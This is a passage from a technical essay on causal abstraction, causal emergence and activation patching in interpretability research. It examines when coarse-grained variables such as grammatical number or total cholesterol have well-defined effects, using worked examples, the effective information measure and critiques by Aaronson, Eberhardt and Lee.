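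Their remedy is to let $\tau$ determine $\omega$. Applying $\tau$ to every low-level state compatible with an intervention gives a set of high-level states. If these are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention translates as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation. $H$ is a $\tau$-abstraction of $L$ if $\tau$ covers every high-level state, the consistency condition holds under this translation whatever the background conditions, and the allowed interventions on $H$ are the translations of those allowed on $L$.

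A researcher can still choose which interventions on $L$ to allow. Strong $\tau$-abstraction removes that choice by allowing every low-level intervention that has a translation. It also requires the translations to include every possible intervention on $H$.

Beckers and Halpern show the difference with an object in the earth's gravitational field. The low-level variables are velocity $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$. The high-level variables are kinetic and potential energy:

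$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2, \qquad P = 9.81\,mh$$

Suppose the three low-level variables (mass, velocity and height) all equal 1, so $K = 0.5$ and $P = 9.81$. A researcher sets the mass to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. An object with a mass of 2 could have any kinetic and potential energy, depending on its velocity and height, so the intervention translates to "do nothing" in the high-level model. That model predicts that the energies stay the same. Both actually double, to 1 and 19.62, so the energies are not a strong $\tau$-abstraction.

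The high-level model is a $\tau$-abstraction if the researcher may only set velocity, height and mass all at once. Each such intervention fixes both energies, and many interventions fix them at the same values. For example, setting velocity, height and mass all to 1 gives $K = 0.5$ and $P = 9.81$, and so does setting velocity to 0.5, height to 0.25 and mass to 4. These realisations can't conflict, because the high-level model contains only the two energies. They would conflict if it also contained momentum, $mv$, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

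Beckers and Halpern expect a third notion, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. These separate groups matter in interpretability because researchers want to know where the low-level model represents each high-level variable, as well as what effect the variable has. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exactness alone doesn't tell them the location.

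### When it is legitimate to exclude realisations

Forbidding changes to mass alone made the energy model consistent. Restricting the allowed interventions also works for the average that failed in the second system. If a researcher only sets $W_1$ and $W_2$ to equal values, then $\bar Z = 2\bar W$ always holds. If the researcher always keeps $W_2$ at 0, then $\bar Z = 3\bar W$, and if $W_1$ is kept at 0 instead, then $\bar Z = \bar W$. All three restricted models are fully consistent, but the size of the effect is different in each. Similarly, total cholesterol would have a well-defined effect on heart disease if only one of the two drugs were allowed.

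So passing the test means little without a good reason for the restriction. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get the right average. Ignoring such cases is reasonable because heaters often have fans that circulate the air, so the heat spreads fairly evenly. This reason depends on how heaters work, not on whether the excluded cases would spoil a theory about temperature. Excluding a cholesterol drug because its results disagree with those of the others would be harder to justify, especially if doctors kept prescribing it.

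In language models, researchers usually patch in only activations that the model computes on some input. They have an independent reason for this restriction, which is that they want to know how the model processes text. This justification is incomplete, because a patched run combines an activation from one prompt with the rest of the computation from another, and there may be no single prompt that produces that combination. The conclusion also applies only to the kinds of activations tested, so anyone who plans to control a model with steering vectors would need to test those too.

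### The worst realisation or the average one

Few high-level models of real systems are exactly consistent. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure how far a model is from consistency. They start with a distance $d$ between high-level states, which depends on what the researcher cares about. For example, a researcher might count only a wrong verb as an error, or might use the difference in logits.

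The first measure takes the worst case over all allowed low-level interventions $i$ and all background conditions $u$, such as prompts:

$$d_{\text{worst}} = \max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(\tau(L_i(u)),\; H_{\omega(i)}(u)\big)$$

(The full definition also picks the most favourable way of matching background conditions between the two models.) The second measure needs what Beckers and colleagues call an intervention distribution, $P(i \mid j)$. This is the probability that someone who carries out the high-level intervention $j$ does so by means of $i$. The measure averages over realisations and background conditions, and then takes the worst high-level intervention:

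$$d_{\text{average}} = \max_{j} \sum_{u} P(u) \sum_{i} P(i \mid j)\; d\big(\tau(L_i(u)),\; H_{j}(u)\big)$$

For the average that failed, the error depends on which realisations are possible, how likely each one is, and whether we take the worst case or the average. Suppose the high-level model is $\bar Z = 2\bar W$, the researcher sets $\bar W$ to 2, and only the three realisations in the table are possible. The model predicts 4, so the errors are 2, 0 and 2, and the worst case is 2. The average error is 1.33 if the three realisations are equally likely, but 0.2 if 90% of interventions use equal values and the rest are split between the other two. If the researcher can instead set the causes to $2 + c$ and $2 - c$ for any number $c$, the error is $|c|$, so the worst case has no upper limit.

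The worst-case error is the right measure for a claim about every realisation, including untried ones, though realisations that would never occur may determine its value. The average error suits a claim about a specific practice, such as patching from a given set of prompts, but it can hide rare and severe failures. Beckers and colleagues also define the probability that the error reaches some threshold. With the 90% distribution, the probability of an error of at least 1 is 10%.

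Interchange intervention accuracy is an average of this kind. The distance is 0 if the output matches the prediction and 1 otherwise, and the choice of donor prompts determines the intervention distribution. Accuracy can therefore be 95% even if one type of donor prompt always produces the wrong output, as long as that type makes up at most 5% of the test set.

### Grouping states by their effects

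So far $\tau$ has been given in advance. Causal feature learning, developed by Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona, instead builds the coarse-grained variable from the effects. It puts two low-level states in the same group if intervening to produce either one gives the same distribution over the outcome:

$$w \sim w' \quad \text{if} \quad P(T \mid do(W = w)) = P(T \mid do(W = w'))$$

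Each group becomes one value of the new variable, so realisations of the same value can't have conflicting effects. In the cholesterol example with a determinate effect, this method would recover total cholesterol. In the example without one, all four combinations of HDL and LDL carry different risks, so the method would keep them separate. In the second system of averages, where $\bar Z = (3W_1 + W_2)/2$, it would replace the plain average of the causes with a weighted one.

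Beckers and colleagues describe a study of the equatorial Pacific climate by Chalupka and colleagues, in which the low-level variables were wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations. Chalupka and colleagues looked for a high-level wind variable with a well-defined effect on a high-level temperature variable, meaning that the effect would be the same whichever pattern of winds realised it. One value of the temperature variable they found corresponded to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. The high-level model was only approximately consistent.

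Something similar is possible in a language model, but it may not be informative. Suppose a researcher sorts every possible output of the attention head by which verb the model then makes more probable. The resulting variable has a well-defined effect on the verb by construction, but this doesn't show that it represents the number of the subject. To show that, the researcher would need to find that ordinary prompts with plural subjects produce outputs in one group and those with singular subjects produce outputs in the other, including prompts that weren't used to choose the groups.

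The philosopher James Woodward proposes conditional irrelevance, a standard that is less demanding than causal abstraction because it doesn't require a complete high-level model. The low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if, once an intervention has fixed the high-level variable, further changes to the details make no difference to the outcome. For one outcome, this is the same idea as a determinate effect. Woodward also accepts approximate irrelevance and rare exceptions. For example, the temperature of a gas can explain its pressure even if a few unusual arrangements of molecules at that temperature would behave differently. The direction that DAS found in pythia-1b does well by this standard on the few changes that researchers have tried.

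### Any algorithm in any network

If realisations conflict, one can look for a better $\tau$. The toy AND network in the first section needed one because its variables lay along rotated directions. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without limits on the map, this search can nearly always succeed, whatever the network is doing.

They study what they call alignment maps. An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to a high-level variable, patches them, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. DAS normally uses a rotation as the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function, and show that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

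- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to match its neurons to the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers only patches whose values come from runs on actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use. Roughly, it holds because each patch combines some coordinates from the donor run with the remaining coordinates from the target run. A flexible enough map can convert each combination separately into an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. Such a map is close to a lookup table of correct answers, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form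 of overfitting.

Such a map could exist without anyone being able to find it, so they also trained some. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The maps were reversible neural networks, and the models were four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet the maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. On the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. Rotations scored nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

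The maps didn't always succeed. In a separate task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs were "same" or both were "different". For one proposed algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed around 50% even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can supply part of the algorithm. Suppose we hypothesize that a system solves the task with two pairs by computing $B_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and then $B_2$ (whether the second pair matches), and comparing the two. The actual circuit computes $D_1$, which is the same as $B_1$, and $D_2$, which is already the final answer, and it copies $D_2$ to the output. A researcher can define $B_2$ as "whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$", which gives the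 right value on every input. But to set $B_2$ to "match", the researcher has to set $D_2$ to the value of $D_1$, and to set $B_2$ to "no match", to the opposite value. The output then changes exactly as the hypothesis predicts, but the comparison of $B_1$ with $B_2$ happens in the researcher's intervention and never in the circuit.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply if the map must be linear, and that this restriction may be advisable where there is reason to think the model represents the variable linearly. But linearity is then an assumption about the model, and patching with linear maps can't test it independently. Evidence is growing that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity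 against its accuracy. Researchers who train classifiers on activations had the same debate earlier and never settled it.

A linear map can also fit a variable that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested on pythia-1b the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. Copying the "gender" coordinate from a prompt about a woman into one about a man shifted the model strongly towards plural verbs, because the map had combined a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated direction that changes the verb. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, though the paper proves that they can also produce such features under stricter assumptions.

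Here the mistake is obvious, because English speakers know that "The woman next to the counter" takes "is". A second experiment tested a plausible hypothesis, that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that changed the tens digit as predicted. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly used those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

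A stricter option is to fix the map in advance instead of fitting it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this by using a projection onto the activations that a simplified network retains. This prevents the map from learning the answers. But the method can find only variables that align with those activations, and the AND network shows that a variable may not align with them.

### Demanding generalisation

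Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. If implementing an algorithm means only that one can control a system as the algorithm predicts, they are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. However, they don't think every such implementation is explanatory. Researchers observe a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including behaviour on new inputs and after further training. A map that works only on the inputs used to fit it does not help them do this.

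There is some evidence that testing how well a map generalises can separate good maps from bad ones. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, in cases that could mislead other prediction methods.

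However, the usual held-out test set is not enough. The maps that scored perfectly on untrained models did so on new sentences, but not on new names. Researchers have to judge how different the test data should be, based on how broad a claim they want to make. The claim "the model represents the subject's number" should hold at least for nouns and sentence structures that weren't used to train the map.

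The same reasoning applies to realisations. If a researcher fits a map using patches from one kind of donor prompt, the fitting may have removed conflicts among those patches, so their agreement is weak evidence. Agreement with realisations not used in the fitting, such as patches from a different kind of donor prompt or a separately obtained steering vector, would be much stronger evidence.

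## Causal emergence and what its scores leave out

Testing a coarse-grained variable on one realisation after another takes many experiments. Calculating a single number that separates good variables from bad ones would be easier. The theory of causal emergence, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013, offers such a number, called effective information. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than a complete description of its smallest parts.

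The claim is correct under Hoel's definitions. But the calculation averages over realisations, so a variable can get a high score even if one of its realisations has the opposite effect from all the others.

### Effective information

The theory applies most simply to a system that moves from state to state in steps, with fixed probabilities (a Markov chain). To find its effective information, one sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and records the next state. The effective information is the mutual information between the two, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other on average. If $P_i$ is the distribution of next states after setting state $i$, and $\bar P$ is the average of these distributions, then

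$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(P_i \,\|\, \bar P) = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far each distribution is from the average. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. The score is high when each state has a predictable outcome and different states have different outcomes.

With four states, the maximum score is 2 bits, which a system reaches if no two states can lead to the same next state. The score is 0 if every state leads to all four with equal probability, or if every state leads to the same one, because in both cases the starting state makes no difference.

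Setting the states equally often is meant to work like randomisation in an experiment. *A primer on causal emergence* compares it to an A/B test of a light switch that turns a bulb on 80% of the time. The test should measure that 80% rate however often people normally use the switch.

Hoel also writes effective information as the product of the system's size, $\log_2 n$, and its effectiveness, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high when the next state is predictable, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same outcome. An on/off switch that controls a bulb perfectly and a dial with 256 settings that perfectly controls 256 levels of brightness both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch scores 1 bit and the dial scores 8 bits.

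### How a coarse description can score higher

Grouping states makes a system smaller, which lowers the maximum score, but the actual score can still rise if effectiveness increases enough. In one of Hoel's examples, states 1 to 7 each move to a random state among 1 to 7, and state 8 stays where it is. The effective information is about 0.54 bits. If we group the first seven states as A and call the eighth B, A always leads to A and B to B, so the effective information rises to 1 bit.

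To calculate the second score, Hoel has to say what it means to set the system to A. The definition is an average over the $k$ states in the group:

$$do(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in A} do(i)$$

In the terms used here, each $do(i)$ is a realisation, and the definition weights all realisations equally. For total cholesterol, this would mean giving each of the two drugs to half the patients and reporting the average risk.

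The averaging does no harm in the eight-state example, because all seven realisations of A keep the system in A. The gain comes from a change in how often each state is set. The system starts in state 8, the only realisation of B, one time in eight under the detailed description and half the time under the coarse one. An even split between two outcomes contains 1 bit of information, while a seven-to-one split contains 0.54.

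Hoel connects this to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, and the sender may have to use some signals more than others to reach it. Suppose that three states move at random among themselves and a fourth stays put. Someone who tries to send a different message with each state transmits 0.81 bits per step, with many errors. Someone who treats the first three as a single signal transmits 1 bit per step without errors. Hoel therefore calls a coarse description a kind of error-correcting code. But a researcher working with the four separate states could also reach 1 bit by setting the fourth half the time and each of the others one time in six.

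The score can rise even in a deterministic system. Hoel gives an example with six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs are on. The gates are deterministic but degenerate, because many combinations of inputs produce the same result. Their effective information is 2.43 bits, while the best coarse description has 3 bits. This case is more relevant to neural networks, which usually have no internal randomness.

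The result depends heavily on the grouping. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey by Yuan and colleagues, describes a network of four on/off variables whose effective information is 1.15 bits. Combining the variables into two pairs raises the score to 1.55 under one rule for when a pair counts as "on", and lowers it to 0.18 under another. Hoel's procedure searches the possible groupings for the one with the highest score.

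### A higher score with conflicting realisations

Now consider a system with 16 states. States 1 to 14 each move to a random state among 1 to 15. State 15 always moves to state 16, and state 16 stays where it is. We group states 1 to 15 as A and call state 16 B.

In the detailed description, two of the 16 starting states lead to state 16, and the other 14 lead elsewhere. The starting state determines only whether the next state is state 16, so the effective information is the entropy of a seven-to-one split, 0.54 bits.

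In the coarse description, setting A means setting each of its 15 states equally often. Fourteen of them keep the system in A, so A leads to A with probability 14/15 and to B with probability 1/15. B always leads to B. If we set A and B equally often, the next state is A with probability 7/15, and

$$EI = H\!\left(\tfrac{7}{15}, \tfrac{8}{15}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,H\!\left(\tfrac{14}{15}, \tfrac{1}{15}\right) \approx 0.997 - 0.177 = 0.82$$

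The score has risen by 0.28 bits, which counts as causal emergence, yet the realisations of A conflict as strongly as they could. If a researcher sets A using any of the first 14 states, the system is certain to stay in A, but if they use state 15, it is certain to move to B. The coarse description predicts a 93% chance of staying in A, which doesn't match any of the realisations.

We can separate the effect of averaging from the effect of reweighting by first keeping the weights of the detailed description:

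| Description | How often each is set | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| 16 separate states | 1/16 each | 0.54 bits |
| A and B | A 15/16, B 1/16 | 0.21 bits |
| A and B | 1/2 each | 0.82 bits |

Averaging over the realisations of A lowers the score by 0.33 bits, so the score does reflect the conflict. But setting B more often adds 0.61 bits, so the score rises overall.

The score also can't distinguish this conflict from ordinary randomness. Suppose we group the same 16 states differently, with 1 to 14 in one group and 15 and 16 in the other. Each state in the first group has a 14/15 chance of staying in the group and a 1/15 chance of leaving it, and both states in the second group always stay. The table of probabilities is identical to the one for A and B, so the score is again 0.82, even though every realisation of a group now has the same effect.

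Hoel's search would not choose A and B, since other groupings of this system score up to 1 bit and have no conflicts. In other systems, however, the highest-scoring grouping can be ambiguous. In one three-state system, state 1 moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, state 2 moves to 1 or 2 with probability 0.4 each and to 3 with probability 0.2, and state 3 stays put. Grouping 1 and 2 together gives 0.76 bits, compared with 0.73 for the separate states and less than 0.1 for either of the other ways of forming two groups. The search would therefore choose this grouping, although its two realisations have different chances of moving to state 3 (0 from state 1 and 20% from state 2).

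### Determinate effects with a lower score

The opposite case needs only four states. State 1 moves to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2. We group 1 and 2 as C, and 3 and 4 as D. Setting C always leads to D and setting D always leads to C, whichever state in the group we use, so neither intervention is ambiguous. But the separate states score 2 bits and the groups only 1, so the coarse description is worse on Hoel's measure.

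The lower score is correct because the detailed description contains more information. It predicts which of the two states in the group comes next. But a researcher who wants to know only whether C has a well-defined effect on the next group can't tell from the score.

Effective information does better on the cholesterol example. When we replace HDL and LDL with their total, the score falls nearly to zero in the first version, where the effect on heart disease is ambiguous, and rises in the second, where the effect is determinate.

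| System | Detailed score (bits) | Coarse score (bits) | Same effect from every realisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel's eight states | 0.54 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 16 states, grouped as A and B | 0.54 | 0.82 | No |
| Four states, grouped as C and D | 2.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Cholesterol and heart disease, first version | 0.21 | 0.01 | No |
| Cholesterol and heart disease, second version | 0.22 | 0.28 | Yes |

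A gain in effective information is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a determinate effect. The cholesterol conflict shows up clearly because the two realisations of Medium have equal weight, whereas the exception in the 16-state system is only one realisation in 15. A search based on this score is most likely to miss severe exceptions that make up a small share of the group.

### Ambiguous interventions and the order of operations

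The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory*, make two objections to Hoel's theory. The first is that its high-level interventions are ambiguous, as in the 16-state example. Hoel's averaging assigns a single effect to $do(A)$, but someone who sets A has to do so through a particular realisation and may get a different effect.

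The second objection is that marginalising and abstracting do not commute in Hoel's method. Marginalising here means skipping an intermediate step and looking only at how the system changes over two steps, and abstracting means grouping the states. Yuan and colleagues note in their survey that grouping the states and then predicting two steps ahead can give a different answer from predicting two steps ahead and then grouping, though one would expect the two to agree.

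A small change to the 16-state system makes the difference large. Suppose that states 1 to 14 now move only among themselves. The scores are still 0.54 and 0.82, and the coarse table is unchanged. According to that table, the system leaves A with probability 1/15 at every step, so it has about a 3% chance of still being in A after 50 steps. But a system that starts in one of the first 14 states never leaves A. If it starts in a random state of A, it has a 93% chance of still being there after 50 steps.

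In the original system, the order makes no difference. After each step, a system still in A is equally likely to be in any of the 15 states, so the average stays accurate over any number of steps. But the realisations still conflict. A coarse description can therefore accurately predict the long-run behaviour of a mixture of realisations while being wrong about each of them.

A grouping of a Markov chain's states is called lumpable if the groups themselves behave like a Markov chain. It is strongly lumpable if this holds for all starting conditions, and weakly lumpable if it holds only for some. The grouping of the original 16 states into A and B is only weakly lumpable. Strong lumpability requires all states in the same group to have the same chance of moving to any given group, which is the consistency condition applied to a Markov chain. *Software in the natural world* (2024), by Fernando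 Rosas and colleagues, builds a different theory of emergence around strong lumpability.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, accept both objections, although they work within Hoel's tradition. They note that the grouping with the highest effective information may not be unique and may not be lumpable. Their alternative avoids choosing a grouping and instead uses the singular values of the table of probabilities, which indicate how many distinct routes through the system carry information and how much each carries. They use these values to estimate how much a good coarse description could gain. But a researcher who already has a variable in mind, such as grammatical number, still has to check whether its realisations agree.

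### Aaronson's objection to the weights

The most widely discussed criticism concerns the weights instead. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a system in which states 1 to 7 all move to state 1, while state 8 stays put. As in Hoel's example, grouping the first seven states raises the score from 0.54 bits to 1. Aaronson argues that this is only a matter of normalisation. Hoel compares an experiment that sets the eight states equally often, which puts the system in the larger group seven times out of eight, with one that sets the two groups equally often.

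If the weights had to match, the coarse description could never score higher than the exact one. The exact state determines the group, so it always predicts what comes next at least as well as the group does. This is known as the data processing inequality. In the 16-state example, matching the weights gives A and B 0.21 bits, compared with 0.54 for the separate states.

Hoel anticipated part of this objection in the 2016 paper, arguing that nature may also set some systems' groups about equally often. The coarse description would then suit the inputs the system really receives. Aaronson responds that nature could just as well produce many other distributions.

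A later reply, in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), is more persuasive. It again uses the example of a light switch. If the weights at the two levels had to match, researchers measuring how strongly the switch controls the bulb would have to account for the atoms in each. No one does this, because "up" and "down" are the options whose effects they want to compare. Interpretability researchers similarly tend to use equal numbers of singular and plural prompts, whatever the proportions in ordinary text. Equal weights for the high-level values are a reasonable choice for an experiment, but they don't show that the coarse description contains information that the detailed one lacks.

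### A dozen measures of causation

Causal emergence would be of limited interest if it depended entirely on one formula and one set of weights. Comolatti and Hoel (2022) therefore tried about a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*. One, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of an effect given its cause minus its probability without that cause. They show that most of these measures combine sufficiency, the probability that the cause produces the effect, and necessity, the probability that the effect fails to occur without the cause.

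They also used three ways of weighting the possible causes. The first uses the long-run frequencies of the system's states when it is left alone. The second weights all states equally. The third considers only states close to the current one, such as those that differ from it in a single on/off variable. They report that causal emergence appears with all the measures and that the choice of weights generally has little effect on whether it occurs.

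This is a good reply to the charge that the phenomenon is peculiar to effective information, but it doesn't address ambiguity. Comolatti and Hoel's model has eight states in two groups of four. They varied how random the moves between states were and how often different moves ended in the same state, but every state in one group always led to the other group. The realisations of a group therefore could not differ in which group came next, so no choice of measure or weights could have revealed a conflict.

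### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel's newer theory drops the size of the system from the score. The score is now either sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, or determinism minus degeneracy, which was called effectiveness in the older theory. The older theory was used to find a single best level of description. The newer one follows a path from the separate states through coarser and coarser groupings, and each level's contribution is whatever it adds to the score.

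Dropping the size changes which groupings count as emergent. In one of Hoel's examples, eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Effective information is 1 bit for both the separate states and the groups, so there is no emergence under the old theory. Under the new one, the score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups. In the four-state example with C and D, both descriptions are perfectly effective, so there is no gain under the new theory either, even though the effects are determinate.

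The change also weakens Aaronson's objection, because the data processing inequality limits the number of bits but not the share of the maximum that a description achieves. With Aaronson's matching weights, the 16-state system achieves 0.54 of a possible 4 bits, a share of 0.14, while A and B achieve 0.21 of a possible 1 bit. The coarse description therefore scores higher even with matching weights. But the conflict over state 15 remains, so this reply does not resolve the ambiguity.

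Hoel addresses the ambiguity with a separate check before calculating any score. He imagines placing a walker on each possible state and following it for five steps, once in the detailed system and once in the coarse one. If the two distributions differ at all, he discards the grouping. The grouping into A and B fails at the first step, because a walker that starts on state 15 is certain to move to B, but the coarse table gives this a probability of only 1/15.

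Earlier work on causal emergence in networks compared only the long-run distributions. A and B would pass that comparison, because in both descriptions the system ends up in state 16 and stays there. They would also pass a test that started walkers evenly across all the states in A. The stricter check detects the problem because it tests each realisation separately.

So the 2025 theory can answer Eberhardt and Lee's first objection as well as their second, but through the check rather than the score. Hoel presents the check as a way to ensure that a coarse description is accurate, and rightly points out that accuracy isn't enough. A single group containing every state would pass, although setting it makes no difference to anything. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) likewise require a coarse description to be admissible and, as a separate condition, to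 improve some chosen property. For a researcher worried about conflicting realisations, the check alone provides the relevant information.

The check is also demanding, since few groupings of a real system would have an error of exactly zero. Janzing and Garrido Mejia suspect that for many everyday high-level variables, the effect depends so much on the method of intervention that even a weak consistency condition would be hard to find. Hoel mentions that the check could be relaxed for large systems. The main question is then how far to relax it, as it is for causal abstraction.

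### Building the constraint into the search

Another approach searches for the coarse variable and enforces accuracy at the same time. The survey by Yuan and colleagues describes a method called the Neural Information Squeezer, which trains neural networks on a record of a system's behaviour. One network, $\phi$, compresses the detailed state $x_t$ into a coarse one. A second, $f$, predicts the next coarse state, and a third, $\phi^\dagger$, turns this back into a detailed prediction. The method looks for a high effective information per dimension, subject to

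$$\lVert \phi^\dagger(f(\phi(x_t))) - x_{t+1} \rVert < \epsilon \quad \text{for every time step } t$$

Without this constraint, a trivial solution is to map every detailed state to the same coarse state and predict that nothing changes. The version of the formula for continuous variables gives this useless description a high score.

The survey presents the constraint as a solution to both ambiguity and the failure to commute. For the states in the record, this is right when $\epsilon$ is small. Two states with the same coarse value lead to the same prediction, so if that prediction is accurate for both, their next states must be nearly the same. But the constraint covers only states that the system has visited. A steering vector could produce an activation that has the same coarse value as a visited state but that no ordinary input produces, and the constraint would not restrict that activation's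 effect. Training a network to reduce its total error also does little to correct its prediction for a rare exception.

### Measurements in neural networks

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information in small networks that classify flowers and handwritten digits. They set all the units in a layer to independent random values and calculated the layer's mutual information with the next layer after sorting the values into bins. The flower classifier had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units, and the digit classifier had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels and used only the digits 0 to 4.

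Effective information changed most when the networks were learning fastest. It stayed roughly flat later, when the networks were still improving on the training data but not on new data. Mattsson and colleagues also found that strengthening a connection can make it less informative. For one common type of unit, the score of a single connection peaks at a weight of about 2.7. Beyond that, most inputs push the receiving unit to one of its extremes, so it responds less to differences between them.

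These results describe how connections between layers develop during training. They compare stages of training, not detailed and coarse descriptions of a network, so they don't test whether any high-level variable has a determinate effect.

Later attempts to apply the measure to larger networks ran into a different problem. According to the survey by Yuan and colleagues, one method treats a trained network as a function with added noise. Its scores rose with the number of dimensions, so detailed descriptions scored too high. The scores also depended mainly on how wide a range of inputs the researchers assumed. The researchers responded by dividing the score by the number of dimensions.

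*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that causal emergence predicts the final reward of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it uses a different measure with the same name. That measure, from Rosas and colleagues, is the total information about the future that the whole system provides but no subset of its parts does. As the survey points out, it is based on correlations in the system's observed behaviour, not on interventions. It therefore can't show whether two ways of setting a variable would have different effects.

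No one appears to have published a measurement of effective information in a large language model, although Hoel suggests AI interpretability as an application of the newer theory. An exact calculation would be infeasible. Mattsson and colleagues used 10 million random samples for layers with at most 25 units. The output of the attention head that handles agreement in pythia-1b has 256 numbers, so even if each could take only two values, an exact calculation would have to set about $10^{77}$ states equally often. Nearly all of these states would be unlike any activation in the model's natural distribution. A score estimated from a sample of them would mainly describe how the model responds to noise, and could easily miss a conflict between two activations that ordinary plural subjects produce.

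## How choices in activation patching change the measured effect

Researchers test an intervention such as "set the subject to plural" with a few hundred or a few thousand patches, rather than trying every activation that counts as plural. Each patch sets many details that the description does not specify. Different choices about those details can change the size or sign of the measured effect, or which parts of the model look important.

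### Six choices behind one patch

| Choice | Two options | What differs inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | "The keys to the cabinet" or "The authors near the senators" | Both subjects are plural, but the saved vectors differ and bring different extra information |
| One donor or an average | One plural prompt or the mean of many | A single donor supplies a vector the model computed, while a mean may match no input |
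| Whole activation or subspace | All 256 numbers of a head's output or one direction | The other 255 directions come from the donor or keep the target's values |
| Layer and position | The subject noun in an early layer or the final token in a later one | Different components receive the change |
| Strength | Part of the way to the donor's value or beyond it | The activation moves a different distance |
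| Later components | Recompute or stay fixed | The result includes or excludes their response to the patch |

The strength is a number $\alpha$ in the formula

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

An ordinary patch has $\alpha = 1$. If a classifier's threshold lies halfway between the two activations, then $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 1.5$ both set the subject to plural, although $\alpha = 1.5$ moves the activation 2.5 times as far.

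Averaging activations can produce a state that no input produces. For example, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle but whose average is at its centre.

The last choice is whether later components recompute after the patch, which is easy to overlook because most patching code recomputes them by default. Suppose a researcher patches head A, and head B in a later layer reads A's output. If B recomputes, the measured effect includes B's response to the patch. If the researcher holds B at its original output, the measured effect excludes that response, even though A has the same value in both cases.

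### What an accuracy of 90% leaves open

If a researcher tries every donor $d$ in a set $D$ on every target prompt $t$ in a set $T$, interchange intervention accuracy is an average over targets of an average over donors:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{t,d} = \hat y_{t,d}\,\right]\right)$$

where $y_{t,d}$ is the model's output after the patch and $\hat y_{t,d}$ is the predicted output. If all the donors have plural subjects, the inner average runs over realisations of the same intervention on the same prompt.

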